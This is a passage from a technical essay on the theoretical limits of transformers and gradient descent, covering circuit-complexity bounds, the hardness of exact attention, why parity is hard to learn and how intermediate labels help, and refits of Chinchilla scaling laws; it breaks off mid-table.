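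The limit on tracking shuffles depends on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a proof that they do. According to Computational Complexity in late November, the proof of VP ≠ VNP provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. OpenAI's models have produced many other results in complexity theory, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists up to 7 October. One of the titles is about depth-three circuits, but none describes a separation of TC0 from NC1.

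The proven limits on threshold circuits are much weaker. In the 1990s Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved that a threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs roughly $n^{1+2.41^{-d}}$ wires to compute the parity of $n$ bits. For a million bits and depth 10, that is only about 0.2% more than one wire per bit. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that a similar bound for an NC1-complete problem would separate TC0 from NC1 if it held with every constant above 1 in place of 2.41.

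Lower bounds for very shallow circuits are stronger. In *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds*, Nag (2026) constructs a problem that circuits with two levels of threshold gates need nearly $n^3$ wires to solve. But a hundred-layer transformer corresponds to more than 900 levels, so this bound does not apply to it.

Cryptography helps explain the lack of progress. Many lower-bound proofs for a weak circuit class identify an easily checked property that most functions have but no function in the class has. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold showed in 1997 that, under standard assumptions, TC0 contains functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. A property of this kind for TC0 would provide such a test. So if those assumptions hold, proving that TC0 and NC1 differ requires another method. Their result also means that a fixed-depth circuit can generate data that no efficient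 algorithm can predict.

Some limits on transformers are unconditional. Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved in 2024 that a transformer with $L$ layers, reading from left to right, can't carry out a chain of $L$ dependent look-ups unless its width grows as a power of the input length. *Pause Tokens* proves that blank tokens let constant-precision transformers compute more, because without them these networks can't compute everything in AC0. Other work proves limits only for restricted circuits. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how mastery of basic skills spreads through a tree of prerequisites. It finds an unconditional limit for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, but leaves the question open for TC0 in general.

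### The running time of exact attention

Each layer of a fixed-depth transformer still makes about $n^2$ comparisons on a context of $n$ tokens, because attention compares every pair of tokens. Whether an algorithm could produce the same output in much less time, say $n^{1.9}$, is a separate question from depth.

The usual argument for this limit starts from the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two sets of $n$ binary vectors, the task is to decide whether some vector in the first set and some vector in the second have no position where both are 1. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) states the conjecture that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a constant $c$ such that no algorithm solves the problem in time $O(n^{2-\varepsilon})$ for vectors of length $c\log n$.

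Attention can solve this problem. Use the vectors $a$ as queries and the vectors $b$ as keys, with scores of $-C\,a\cdot b$ for $C=4\ln n$. An orthogonal pair then has weight 1, and every other pair has weight at most $n^{-4}$. Give all these keys the value 1, and add one more key with value 0 and a score of $-C/2$, so that its weight is $n^{-2}$. The output for a query is

$$\frac{S}{S+n^{-2}},$$

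where $S$ is the total weight of the original keys. If the query has an orthogonal partner, $S$ is at least 1 and the output is almost 1. Otherwise $S$ is at most $n^{-3}$ and the output is below $1/n$. A faster algorithm for attention would therefore refute the conjecture, even if its output were only approximate. Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved a more refined result in 2023. When the numbers in the queries and keys are small enough, approximate attention takes nearly linear time.

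The orthogonal vectors conjecture follows from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), the hypothesis that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a clause length $k$ for which satisfiability with $N$ variables can't be solved in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)N}$ steps. Suppose we split the variables into halves and write a vector for each of the $2^{N/2}$ settings of each half, with a 0 for every clause the setting satisfies and a 1 for every other clause. Two vectors from different halves are orthogonal exactly when their settings together satisfy the whole formula, so a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would solve satisfiability faster than SETH allows.

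SETH implies the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, so when the weaker hypothesis was disproved in October 2026, SETH was too. This does not give a faster algorithm for attention, because the argument turns fast algorithms for orthogonal vectors into fast algorithms for satisfiability, and not the reverse. As Computational Complexity notes, the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true.

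A different hypothesis might replace SETH. The new satisfiability algorithms are for clauses of fixed length. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) instead assumes that exhaustive search is nearly optimal for a particular family of formulas whose clauses grow logarithmically, and derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from that assumption. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues for lower bounds that need no hypothesis and pursues them for constant-depth circuits. Such a bound wouldn't rule out a fast ordinary program, which may correspond to a deep circuit.

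There are good reasons for caution about any replacement. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports that two other popular conjectures about running time failed in the same month. One held that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes essentially quadratic time, but a new algorithm takes $O(n^{1.9992})$. A similar improvement for attention would refute the conjecture but save only about 1% on a million tokens, even ignoring constant factors.

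### The cost of limited depth in training loss

All these limits concern the worst case at arbitrarily large lengths, whereas training loss is an average over real data. For shuffles, the average case is about as hard as the worst. We can take any sequence of shuffles, insert a random shuffle after each one, and undo it at the start of the next. Combining each original shuffle with its neighbours gives a completely random sequence, and undoing the last random shuffle recovers the original answer. If a network were right on 51% of random sequences of every length, many copies running in parallel, each with different random shuffles, could solve every sequence in constant depth by majority vote.

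So if TC0 and NC1 differ, even when circuits can differ arbitrarily between lengths, every fixed-depth network is right less than 51% of the time at some lengths. By the concavity of the logarithm, its average loss on the final arrangement at those lengths is at least about 0.97 bits, while the Bayes-optimal predictor's loss is zero. The actual loss is probably nearer 5.9 bits, because a fixed-depth network can compute whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which leaves 60 equally likely arrangements.

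But this adds very little to the loss on the whole text. A list of 1,024 random shuffles has an entropy of about 7,073 bits, so 5.9 extra bits at the end raise the total by less than 0.1%. If the text includes the arrangement after every shuffle, each pass needs to apply only one shuffle, and the extra loss disappears.

A deep network may not be constrained by its depth on documents of ordinary length. If Merrill and Sabharwal's trend continued, a hundred layers could track more than ten million shuffles, provided training found suitable weights. Limited depth should matter most for text that gives the result of a long calculation without the steps, such as the output of a program or the final position in a chess game. Nobody has measured how much of the loss on ordinary text comes from such passages. Their share is probably small, but someone who asks a model to predict a program's output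 needs those tokens to be right.

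## Functions that a small network can compute but gradient descent cannot learn

A network may be deep enough to compute a function and still fail to learn it, because training has to find suitable weights among a huge number of possible settings. No efficient method can learn certain functions. Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks, also fails on some functions that a different algorithm learns in a fraction of a second.

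### Learning small circuits would break encryption

Public-key ciphers such as RSA provide functions that are easy to compute but hard to learn. Alice publishes a program that encrypts messages, and keeps a secret number that makes decryption easy. An eavesdropper, Eve, can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, and each ciphertext paired with its message is a labelled example of the decryption function. A small circuit containing Alice's number computes that function, so if Eve had an efficient method for learning small circuits from examples, she could read Alice's messages.

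*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) developed this argument into a proof. An efficient learner for Boolean formulae, finite automata or constant-depth threshold circuits could break RSA, even if it predicted only slightly better than chance. The learner may produce any predictor that is efficient to run, so the result covers every architecture and training method. It is directly relevant to transformers because they can compute everything in TC0 if they have enough blank tokens.

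The dataset whose records share one secret key poses the same problem. To isolate the weaknesses of gradient descent, we need a function that some other efficient method can learn.

### Parity over a hidden subset

The standard example is parity. Someone secretly picks a subset $S$ of $d$ positions. Each training example has $d$ random bits and a label for whether the number of ones at the positions in $S$ is odd or even.

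A very small network can compute the label. Let $m$ be the number of ones in the subset, and let $[z]_+$ be the larger of $z$ and 0. The sum

$$[m]_+-2[m-1]_++2[m-2]_+-2[m-3]_++\cdots$$

is 0 at $m=0$, rises to 1 at $m=1$, falls back to 0 at $m=2$, and so on. Each term is one ReLU unit, a common type of artificial neuron, so a single hidden layer needs only one unit for each position in the subset.

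Finding the subset is also easy. Each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, in $d$ unknowns that record which positions belong to $S$. For 50 bits, it takes about 52 random examples on average to determine all the unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations, then finds their values in roughly $50^3=125{,}000$ operations.

### Why the gradient carries almost no information

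Gradient descent calculates how the average loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. For parity, the calculated changes are nearly the same whichever subset is the target.

To see why, we can write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, so that the parity of $S$ is the product $\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$. If we multiply the parities of two different subsets, the positions they share cancel, because $x_i^2=1$. At least one random sign remains, so the product averages to zero and the two parities are uncorrelated.

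Now let $p_w(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$. For squared loss, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_w(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\big].$$

Only the second term depends on the target. It measures the correlation between the target and the network's sensitivity to each weight. Since the parities are uncorrelated, a function's squared correlations with them sum to at most its mean square. If $G^2$ bounds the mean square of $\nabla p_w(x)$ and there are $N$ possible subsets, the squared size of the target-dependent part of the gradient, averaged over those subsets, is at most $G^2/N$. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove this bound for squared loss and for a family of classification losses.

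| Target | Possible subsets | Typical size of the target-dependent part |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 3 of 40 bits | 9,880 | At most $G/99$ |
| Parity of any subset of 50 bits | $2^{50}\approx1.1\times10^{15}$ | At most $G/34$ million |
| Parity of 20 of 100 bits | About $5\times10^{20}$ | At most $G/23$ billion |

For 50 bits, the useful part of the gradient is about as small as the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Detecting it amid the random variation between examples would take around $10^{15}$ examples, about as many as there are subsets of the bits. The bound holds for any architecture at any setting of its weights, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help unless doing so greatly increases $G$.

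Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with $10d$ hidden units, more than enough to compute any of the parities. Accuracy fell as $d$ grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

Gradient descent fails here because the loss is too flat almost everywhere to indicate which direction would reduce it. This can happen without poor local minima, where every small change makes the loss worse. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses parity to show that full-batch gradient descent can't learn every ReLU network of width proportional to $n$ in polynomially many steps, though most networks in that class may still be easy to learn.

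### Statistical queries and their limits

The usual general explanation is the statistical-query framework, introduced by Michael Kearns. In this framework, a learner chooses a function of an example and its label, with values between $-1$ and 1, and receives the function's average with an error of at most a tolerance $\tau$. It never sees individual examples. Gradients are averages of this kind, so the framework covers gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients.

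Suppose the target is the parity of some subset of 50 bits and $\tau$ is 0.001. The oracle can answer each query as if the labels were coin flips, unless the target's correlation with the query exceeds 0.001. By the same sum-of-squares argument, at most a million parities have a correlation that large with any one query. Each query therefore rules out at most a million of the $2^{50}$ subsets, and the learner needs about a billion queries to rule out all of them.

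In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out two weaknesses in this explanation. The theorem allows the oracle's errors to be adversarial, whereas the errors in real training come from random sampling. It also shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, so it can't explain why networks fail on a particular one, such as the parity of all the bits.

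Shoshani and Shamir prove such a result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, random starting weights and random noise added at every step. For any fixed subset, the expected loss stays exponentially close to that of a useless network unless the training time or some other setting is exponential in the size of the subset. A ReLU unit gets a useful gradient if its weights pick out exactly the right bits, but random weights almost never do, so the weights drift at random. The theorem's constants are loose: for a million steps with noise of variance 1, it applies only to subsets of more than about 2,200 bits, whereas training failed in the experiments at around 30.

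*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) studies ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), without the artificial noise. Each step estimates the gradient from one randomly drawn example. The target is the sine of a weighted sum of $d$ inputs, a continuous counterpart of parity. If the learning rate is small enough, the loss of a two-layer network hardly changes for $e^{d^{1/3}}$ steps, even when the network's units compute sines. This number of steps eventually exceeds every polynomial in $d$, but for 1,000 inputs it is only about 22,000.

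### Networks built to emulate other learners

Gradient descent can learn parity on some specially designed networks, so no theorem can show that it fails on every network. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, constructed networks in which SGD, updating on one example at a time, emulates any efficient learning algorithm. The designer chooses the connections and starting weights so that the weights serve as memory and each update carries out part of a program. If the program is Gaussian elimination, the network learns parity. The construction tolerates a small amount of noise.

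Averaging the gradient over all the examples removes this ability. Abbe and Sandon prove that with full gradients and even exponentially small random noise, no polynomial-size network learns parities in polynomially many steps, whatever its starting weights. Averaging mixes together the details that an algorithm could use from the gradient of a single example.

What gradient descent can learn depends on numerical precision and on the batch size, which is the number of examples averaged at each step. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) considers batches of $b$ examples and gradients rounded to multiples of $\rho$. If $b\rho<1/8$, SGD on a suitable network can emulate any learner that uses individual examples. With $\rho=1/256$, this works for batches of fewer than 32 examples. If $b$ is much larger than $(\log n)/\rho^2$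 for $n$-bit inputs, SGD can do no more than a statistical-query learner. The average of $b$ zeros and ones is a multiple of $1/b$, so the contribution of one example is lost if the rounding is too coarse. Full-batch training can also emulate any learner if the precision is fine enough for the size of the training set.

In principle, gradient descent can match the best efficient learner, but only if someone builds that learner into the network. For networks that start from ordinary random weights, the failed experiments are a better guide to what gradient descent can learn.

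### Sparse parities and progress under a flat loss curve

Gradient descent can learn parities of a few bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested 15 network configurations on parities of two, three or four out of 10, 20 or 30 bits. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration learned every task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The number of steps for $k$ out of $n$ bits grew roughly as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$, which is close to the lower limit for statistical-query algorithms.

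In most runs, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. None of a million runs succeeded early, as some would have if the networks had been guessing at random until they found the subset. The length of the plateau also depended mostly on the starting weights, and much less on which examples the network saw.

The gradient at the start of training already weakly indicates which bits matter. If a single ReLU unit starts with all its weights at 1 and the target is the parity $\chi_S(x)$ of a subset $S$ of 4 out of 41 bits, the gradient for weight $i$ depends on the correlation between $x_i\,\chi_S(x)$ and whether most of the inputs are $+1$. When bit $i$ is in the subset, multiplying by $x_i$ leaves a parity of three bits. Otherwise it creates a parity of five, which has a much weaker correlation with the majority. The gradient is about 0.0016 in magnitude for the four relevant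 weights and 0.00013 for the rest, so the first steps move the relevant weights about 12 times as far, long before the network's predictions improve.

Barak and colleagues observed this progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. The distance grew steadily while the loss was flat. They also proved that an idealised network spends almost all of its training with an error of at least 49% before it suddenly succeeds. A network can therefore still be learning while its loss is flat, although for a large subset the plateau can outlast any feasible training run.

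Larger networks don't remove the difficulty. Widening the network eventually stopped reducing the training time on the parity of 3 out of 40 bits. On some larger problems, training time grew faster with $n$ than the trend from smaller problems suggested.

### Functions that networks learn in stages

A complicated function can be much easier to learn if it includes simpler terms that involve some of the same bits. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, proved that a form of gradient-based training can learn functions whose terms build on one another in this way. For example,

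$$z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

is a staircase in four of the inputs. The network first detects $z_1$, which correlates directly with the target. Once it has found $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ reveals $z_2$, and so on. The product $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ on its own gives no such help, so the network has to find all four inputs at once.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalised this idea to a quantity called the leap. Arrange the terms in the order that keeps the largest jump as small as possible, where a jump is the number of new inputs that a term introduces. The leap $L$ is the size of that largest jump. They conjecture that SGD needs about $d^{\max(L-1,1)}$ steps when the target depends on a fixed number of the $d$ inputs. For 100 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

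| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 1 | $10^2$ |
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 4 | $10^6$ |
| $z_1+z_1\cdots z_5+z_1\cdots z_9+z_1\cdots z_{14}$ | 5 | $10^8$ |
| $z_1\cdots z_{14}$ | 14 | $10^{26}$ |

When trained on the third target, a network with 300 hidden units showed error that fell in steps separated by plateaus as it learned one term after another. The conjecture excludes some exceptional choices of coefficients. The proof covers only Gaussian inputs, two-layer networks and a modified form of SGD that trains one layer at a time.

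### Labels for the intermediate steps

Training data can also supply the missing stages. In an experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each input consisted of $k$ pictures of sloping lines, and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped one way. Networks that also trained on the slope of each line learned much faster than networks trained only on the final label. For larger $k$, the networks trained only on the final label made no progress.

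Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that a recurrent network can learn the parity of half its input bits in polynomial time if each training sequence includes the parities of pairs of bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on. Without these intermediate labels, the problem is exponentially hard. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns parity in a single gradient update when it trains on the correct intermediate values.

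Computing the parity of 20 out of 100 bits takes 19 steps, each of which multiplies two earlier values. At most 118 earlier values are available at any step, so there are at most 6,903 pairs to consider, compared with $5\times10^{20}$ possible subsets of 20 bits. Each intermediate label correlates with the product of the right pair, and together the labels identify the subset.

Wies and colleagues extend the result to every function that an efficient algorithm can compute. If the records with a shared secret key included enough of the cipher's intermediate values, a network could learn to predict their bits, because these extra labels would reveal information that a secure cipher hides.

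Labels for intermediate steps also help a network that must answer without writing the steps out. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) compared ways of training four-layer transformers on parity. Models that wrote out the steps were always right on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. Of the 18 models that wrote no steps but were trained on the running result at each position, 15 learned the task. Models trained only on the final answer reached 66% accuracy on 8 bits and 50% on longer inputs. Four layers were enough to compute the answer directly, so the difference came from the training signal.

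Gradient descent can even find weights that compute a parity without written steps, if the network first learns with them. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained transformers to write out each step of a calculation, then gradually removed the steps from the training data. For a simplified transformer, they prove that this procedure produces a network that computes a sparse parity directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for parities that depend on a fixed fraction of the bits, using a transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers for $k$ relevant bits.

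In experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues on tasks such as adding numbers modulo $n$, networks trained by the indirect route became less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of input as they absorbed more steps. Some tasks, especially addition modulo a prime, were also harder to absorb.

### Easier examples first

A curriculum can help without any extra labels. Suppose the target is the parity of 20 out of 100 bits, and each input bit is $-1$ only 5% of the time instead of half the time. The label then has a covariance of $0.9^{19}-0.9^{21}\approx0.026$ with each relevant bit and zero with each irrelevant one. Several thousand examples are enough to distinguish the relevant bits from the others. Once a network has found the relevant bits, it can predict their parity on uniformly random inputs.

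Training on a distribution that differs from the test distribution can make learning easier. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that some classes of functions can be learned from some other training distribution but not from the test distribution itself. However, *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) notes that such proofs for parity rely on tailored data, specialised networks or unusual training methods.

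*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) uses a curriculum in which the transformer creates its own intermediate values. In one phase it learns to predict the parity of the first $k$ bits and stores its result in an extra token. It can use that token in the next phase to predict the parity of $k+1$ bits. On parities of hidden subsets, this method did substantially better than a curriculum that changed only the data.

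Ordinary text has no such schedule, but some of its answers come with worked solutions. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) models this with a mixture of sequences, most of which give only the bits and their parity, while a few also include the steps. A transformer is first trained to predict these sequences, then trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. Tsilivis and colleagues found that a mixture of short and long solutions may be enough for learning without a planned curriculum.

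### The gap between the compute-bounded and reachable optima

The table gives the log loss on a one-bit answer, in bits, for uniformly random inputs and data that contain only final answers:

| Target | Compute-bounded optimum | Ordinary gradient descent | Best known efficient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 3 of 40 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity of 20 of 100 bits | 0 | About 1 | 0 |
| Parity of 500 of 1,000 bits, with a tenth of the labels flipped | 0.47 | About 1 | About 1 |
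| One bit encrypted with a fixed secret key | 0 | About 1 | About 1 |

Flipped labels make the linear equations inconsistent, so Gaussian elimination no longer works. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), the best known algorithm for noisy parities takes $2^{O(d/\log d)}$ time, but the problem becomes tractable when the data include step-by-step solutions.

More computation closes these gaps very slowly. If training time grows in proportion to the number of subsets, a thousandfold increase in computation lets gradient descent learn parities on strings only about ten bits longer. As with the card shuffles, the effect on average loss may still be small. On a record of 100 random bits followed by their parity, the trained network's total loss is 101 bits instead of 100.

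Gradient descent falls furthest short of what a network can compute when the target has almost no correlation with any simpler function. The gap shrinks when the data contain partial results or easier versions of the problem. Much of language probably has this structure, since people also have to learn it in stages. Barak and colleagues left open how often tasks in language and programming require a search like the one for a hidden parity.

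## Compute-optimal training and what the fitted loss floor measures

The same number of operations can train a large network on a little data or a small network on a lot, and this choice affects how well the trained network predicts. Developers call a training run compute-optimal if no other choice of network size and amount of data would give a lower loss for the same number of operations. Such a run can still fall far short of the compute-bounded optimum, because some other program may predict better within the same limit.

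### Splitting a budget between parameters and data

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants. $E$ is the loss that remains when $N$ and $D$ are both infinite. Researchers call it the irreducible loss, and $L-E$ the reducible loss.

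Training takes about $C=6ND$ operations, so with a fixed budget a 1% increase in $N$ requires a 1% cut in $D$. The larger network lowers the term $A/N^\alpha$ by about $\alpha$%, and the smaller dataset raises $B/D^\beta$ by about $\beta$%. At the best split these changes cancel:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^\alpha}=\frac{\beta B}{D^\beta}.$$

Substituting $D=C/6N$ gives

$$N^*=G\left(\frac C6\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad D^*=\frac1G\left(\frac C6\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad L^*-E\;\propto\;C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},$$

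where $G=(\alpha A/\beta B)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$. If $\alpha=\beta$, the best size and the best amount of data both grow as $\sqrt C$.

Growing parameter count and data together has some theoretical support. In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) studied data generated by an infinitely wide network and a learner that does exact Bayesian inference with a network of limited width. They bounded the excess loss over the entropy by the sum of two terms, one shrinking with more data and the other with more width. Minimising the bound for a fixed compute budget $C$ gives a parameter count proportional to $\sqrt C$, apart from logarithmic factors. They conjecture that the bound is nearly tight but haven't proved it.

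### The 2022 constants and the 2024 correction

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's results from the colours of the points in a published figure, and fitted the formula again. They found that the 2022 constants described the data poorly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up. The paper had also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The table uses the unrounded values, with losses in nats per token:

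| | 2022 fit | 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | 0.339 and 0.285 | 0.348 and 0.366 |
| Best $N$ grows as | $C^{0.46}$ | $C^{0.51}$ |
| Reducible loss falls as | $C^{-0.155}$ | $C^{-0.178}$ |
| Best split of $5.9\times10^{23}$ operations | 41 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |

That budget is the one DeepMind used for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The 2024 constants recommend almost the same split. The 2022 constants recommend 59 tokens per parameter, and the ratio rises slowly with the budget. (Besiroglu and colleagues put it at about 70.)

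The wrong split is a cheap mistake. If the 2024 constants are right, a run with the 2022 split would end only 0.003 nats above the best loss, which 13% more compute would make up. The error in $E$ matters more, although the two fits are hard to tell apart over most of the range of the original runs, roughly $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ operations:

| Training operations | Loss, 2022 fit | Loss, 2024 fit | Difference |
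|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 2.922 | 2.927 | 0.005 |
| $10^{21}$ | 2.295 | 2.306 | 0.010 |
| $5.9\times10^{23}$ | 1.918 | 1.974 | 0.056 |
| $10^{26}$ | 1.795 | 1.880 | 0.085 |
| Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.124 |

The change in $E$ is about four times the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for $E$. It is also nearly as large as the reducible loss at Chinchilla's budget, which is 0.157 nats under the 2024 fit and 0.224 under the 2022 fit. Finzi and colleagues used the 2022 constants to estimate that a trillion tokens of language contain 90 billion bits of structure. The 2024 constants would give about 71 billion.

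### Fits from 2026

The formula assumes that the benefit of extra parameters doesn't depend on the amount of data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, tested this on two large sets of runs and found that it fails. Increasing $N$ and $D$ together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate improvements. They therefore added one exponent:

$$L(N,D)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}.$$

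With $k=1$ this is DeepMind's formula. Letting $k$ vary made the predictions more accurate and lowered $E$ a great deal:

| Runs | $E$ with $k=1$ | $E$ with $k$ fitted | Fitted $k$ | Error on much larger runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own | 1.75 | 1.14 | 0.31 | Fell from 5.2% to 0.7% |
| Farseer, a published set | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.41 | Fell from 2.5% to 2.3% |

Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the loss on the Farseer data could fall almost to zero. When $k$ is below 1, the reducible loss falls more slowly at large scales, so it can account for flattening that the older formula attributes to $E$. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the runs determine the total loss over the range tested, but not how much of it would remain at any scale. On DeepMind's original data, the fitted $k$ was much closer to 1, and the extra exponent made little difference.

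The exponent also changes the recommended split of compute between parameters and tokens. On the Farseer data, the best number of tokens per parameter falls as the compute budget grows, and the two formulas' values for it differ by a factor of about ten at ten times the largest budget tested. On Meta's runs, the best number rises with the budget.

Even with DeepMind's formula, the data may not determine the constants well. The standard procedure starts from a grid of guesses, improves each one, and keeps the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied it to four published sets of runs, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. These fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 on one set and 146 on another. Part of the variation comes from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors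 2% to 180% above the minimum. But on artificial data, two fits with errors within 1% of a proven minimum still gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of 75 for a loss far beyond the data.

Another popular method trains networks of several sizes with the same compute budget, fits a parabola to their losses and takes the parabola's lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic errors in this method. The true curve is lopsided unless $\alpha=\beta$, so a parabola can put the minimum in the wrong place, especially when the tested sizes aren't centred on the true minimum.

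### Better methods at the same budget

All these fits describe one architecture and one training method, and optimise only $N$ and $D$. No choice of $N$ and $D$ lets ordinary gradient descent learn the parity of a hidden subset of 20 out of 100 bits with a feasible amount of compute, but Gaussian elimination identifies the subset in about a million operations. Changing the data can also change the best split. Besiroglu and colleagues cite DeepSeek's finding that the optimal number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text.

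The cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly, which suggests that compute-optimal runs don't produce the best predictors possible for their compute. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September). In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

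Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this fall. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of AI is falling six times as fast as the price of computation. If that compares exponential rates, computation gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, and everything else contributes a further factor of more than eight each year. Some of the rest is commercial, since companies can charge a premium when a level of performance is new, and one reader of the article pointed out that investors may be subsidising prices. Still, it would be hard to explain a 725-fold fall in 18 months without much more efficient models. A program that nobody had yet found in January 2025 could have answered those questions at a small fraction of the cost.

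*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the annual fall in price, which range from 3-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from 21,024 posted prices and found that the quality-adjusted price per token roughly halves each year. Leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models but moved the annual rate by 0.49 log points, compared with a main estimate of 0.73. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, which probably explains much of the difference between its estimate and Zhu's.

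### Compute per answer

These prices are for running models, whereas the Chinchilla formula concerns the compute used to train them. After training, a network takes about $2N$ operations to process a token, a third of what it takes during training. A developer can therefore use less compute on every answer by training a smaller network for longer.

With the 2024 constants, a network half the size of the compute-optimal one at Chinchilla's budget can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens. Training then takes 26% more compute, but running the network takes half as much. After about two trillion tokens of use, the compute saved equals the extra compute spent on training. A model that takes less compute to run may therefore have taken more to train, so a falling price per answer doesn't prove that training efficiency has improved as much.

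A model can also use more compute per answer, without any change to the network, by writing out more intermediate steps. Zhu found that the price of a completed task has stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

The compute-bounded optimum depends on how much compute it takes to run a predictor, while the training budget limits the search for a predictor and so determines the reachable optimum. The fitted curves combine the two limits because each extra parameter increases the compute needed both to train the network and to run it. The curves also describe losses measured after a single pass through the layers for each token, without the network writing out intermediate steps.

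### What the floor includes

$E$ is usually interpreted as the entropy of text, including by Majumdar. The argument is that a large enough network with enough data will match the true distribution, leaving only the entropy. This holds in Jeon and Van Roy's setting, where an infinitely wide version of the learner's own network generates the data, so a wider learner can always get closer to the true distribution.

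The objection is that a fit puts into $E$ everything that doesn't visibly shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow, whatever its cause. In an earlier paper, Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, split the expected loss of a learning algorithm into four parts:

| Part of the loss | Cause |
|---|---|
| Bayes error | The entropy of the outcome, even for someone who knows the source |
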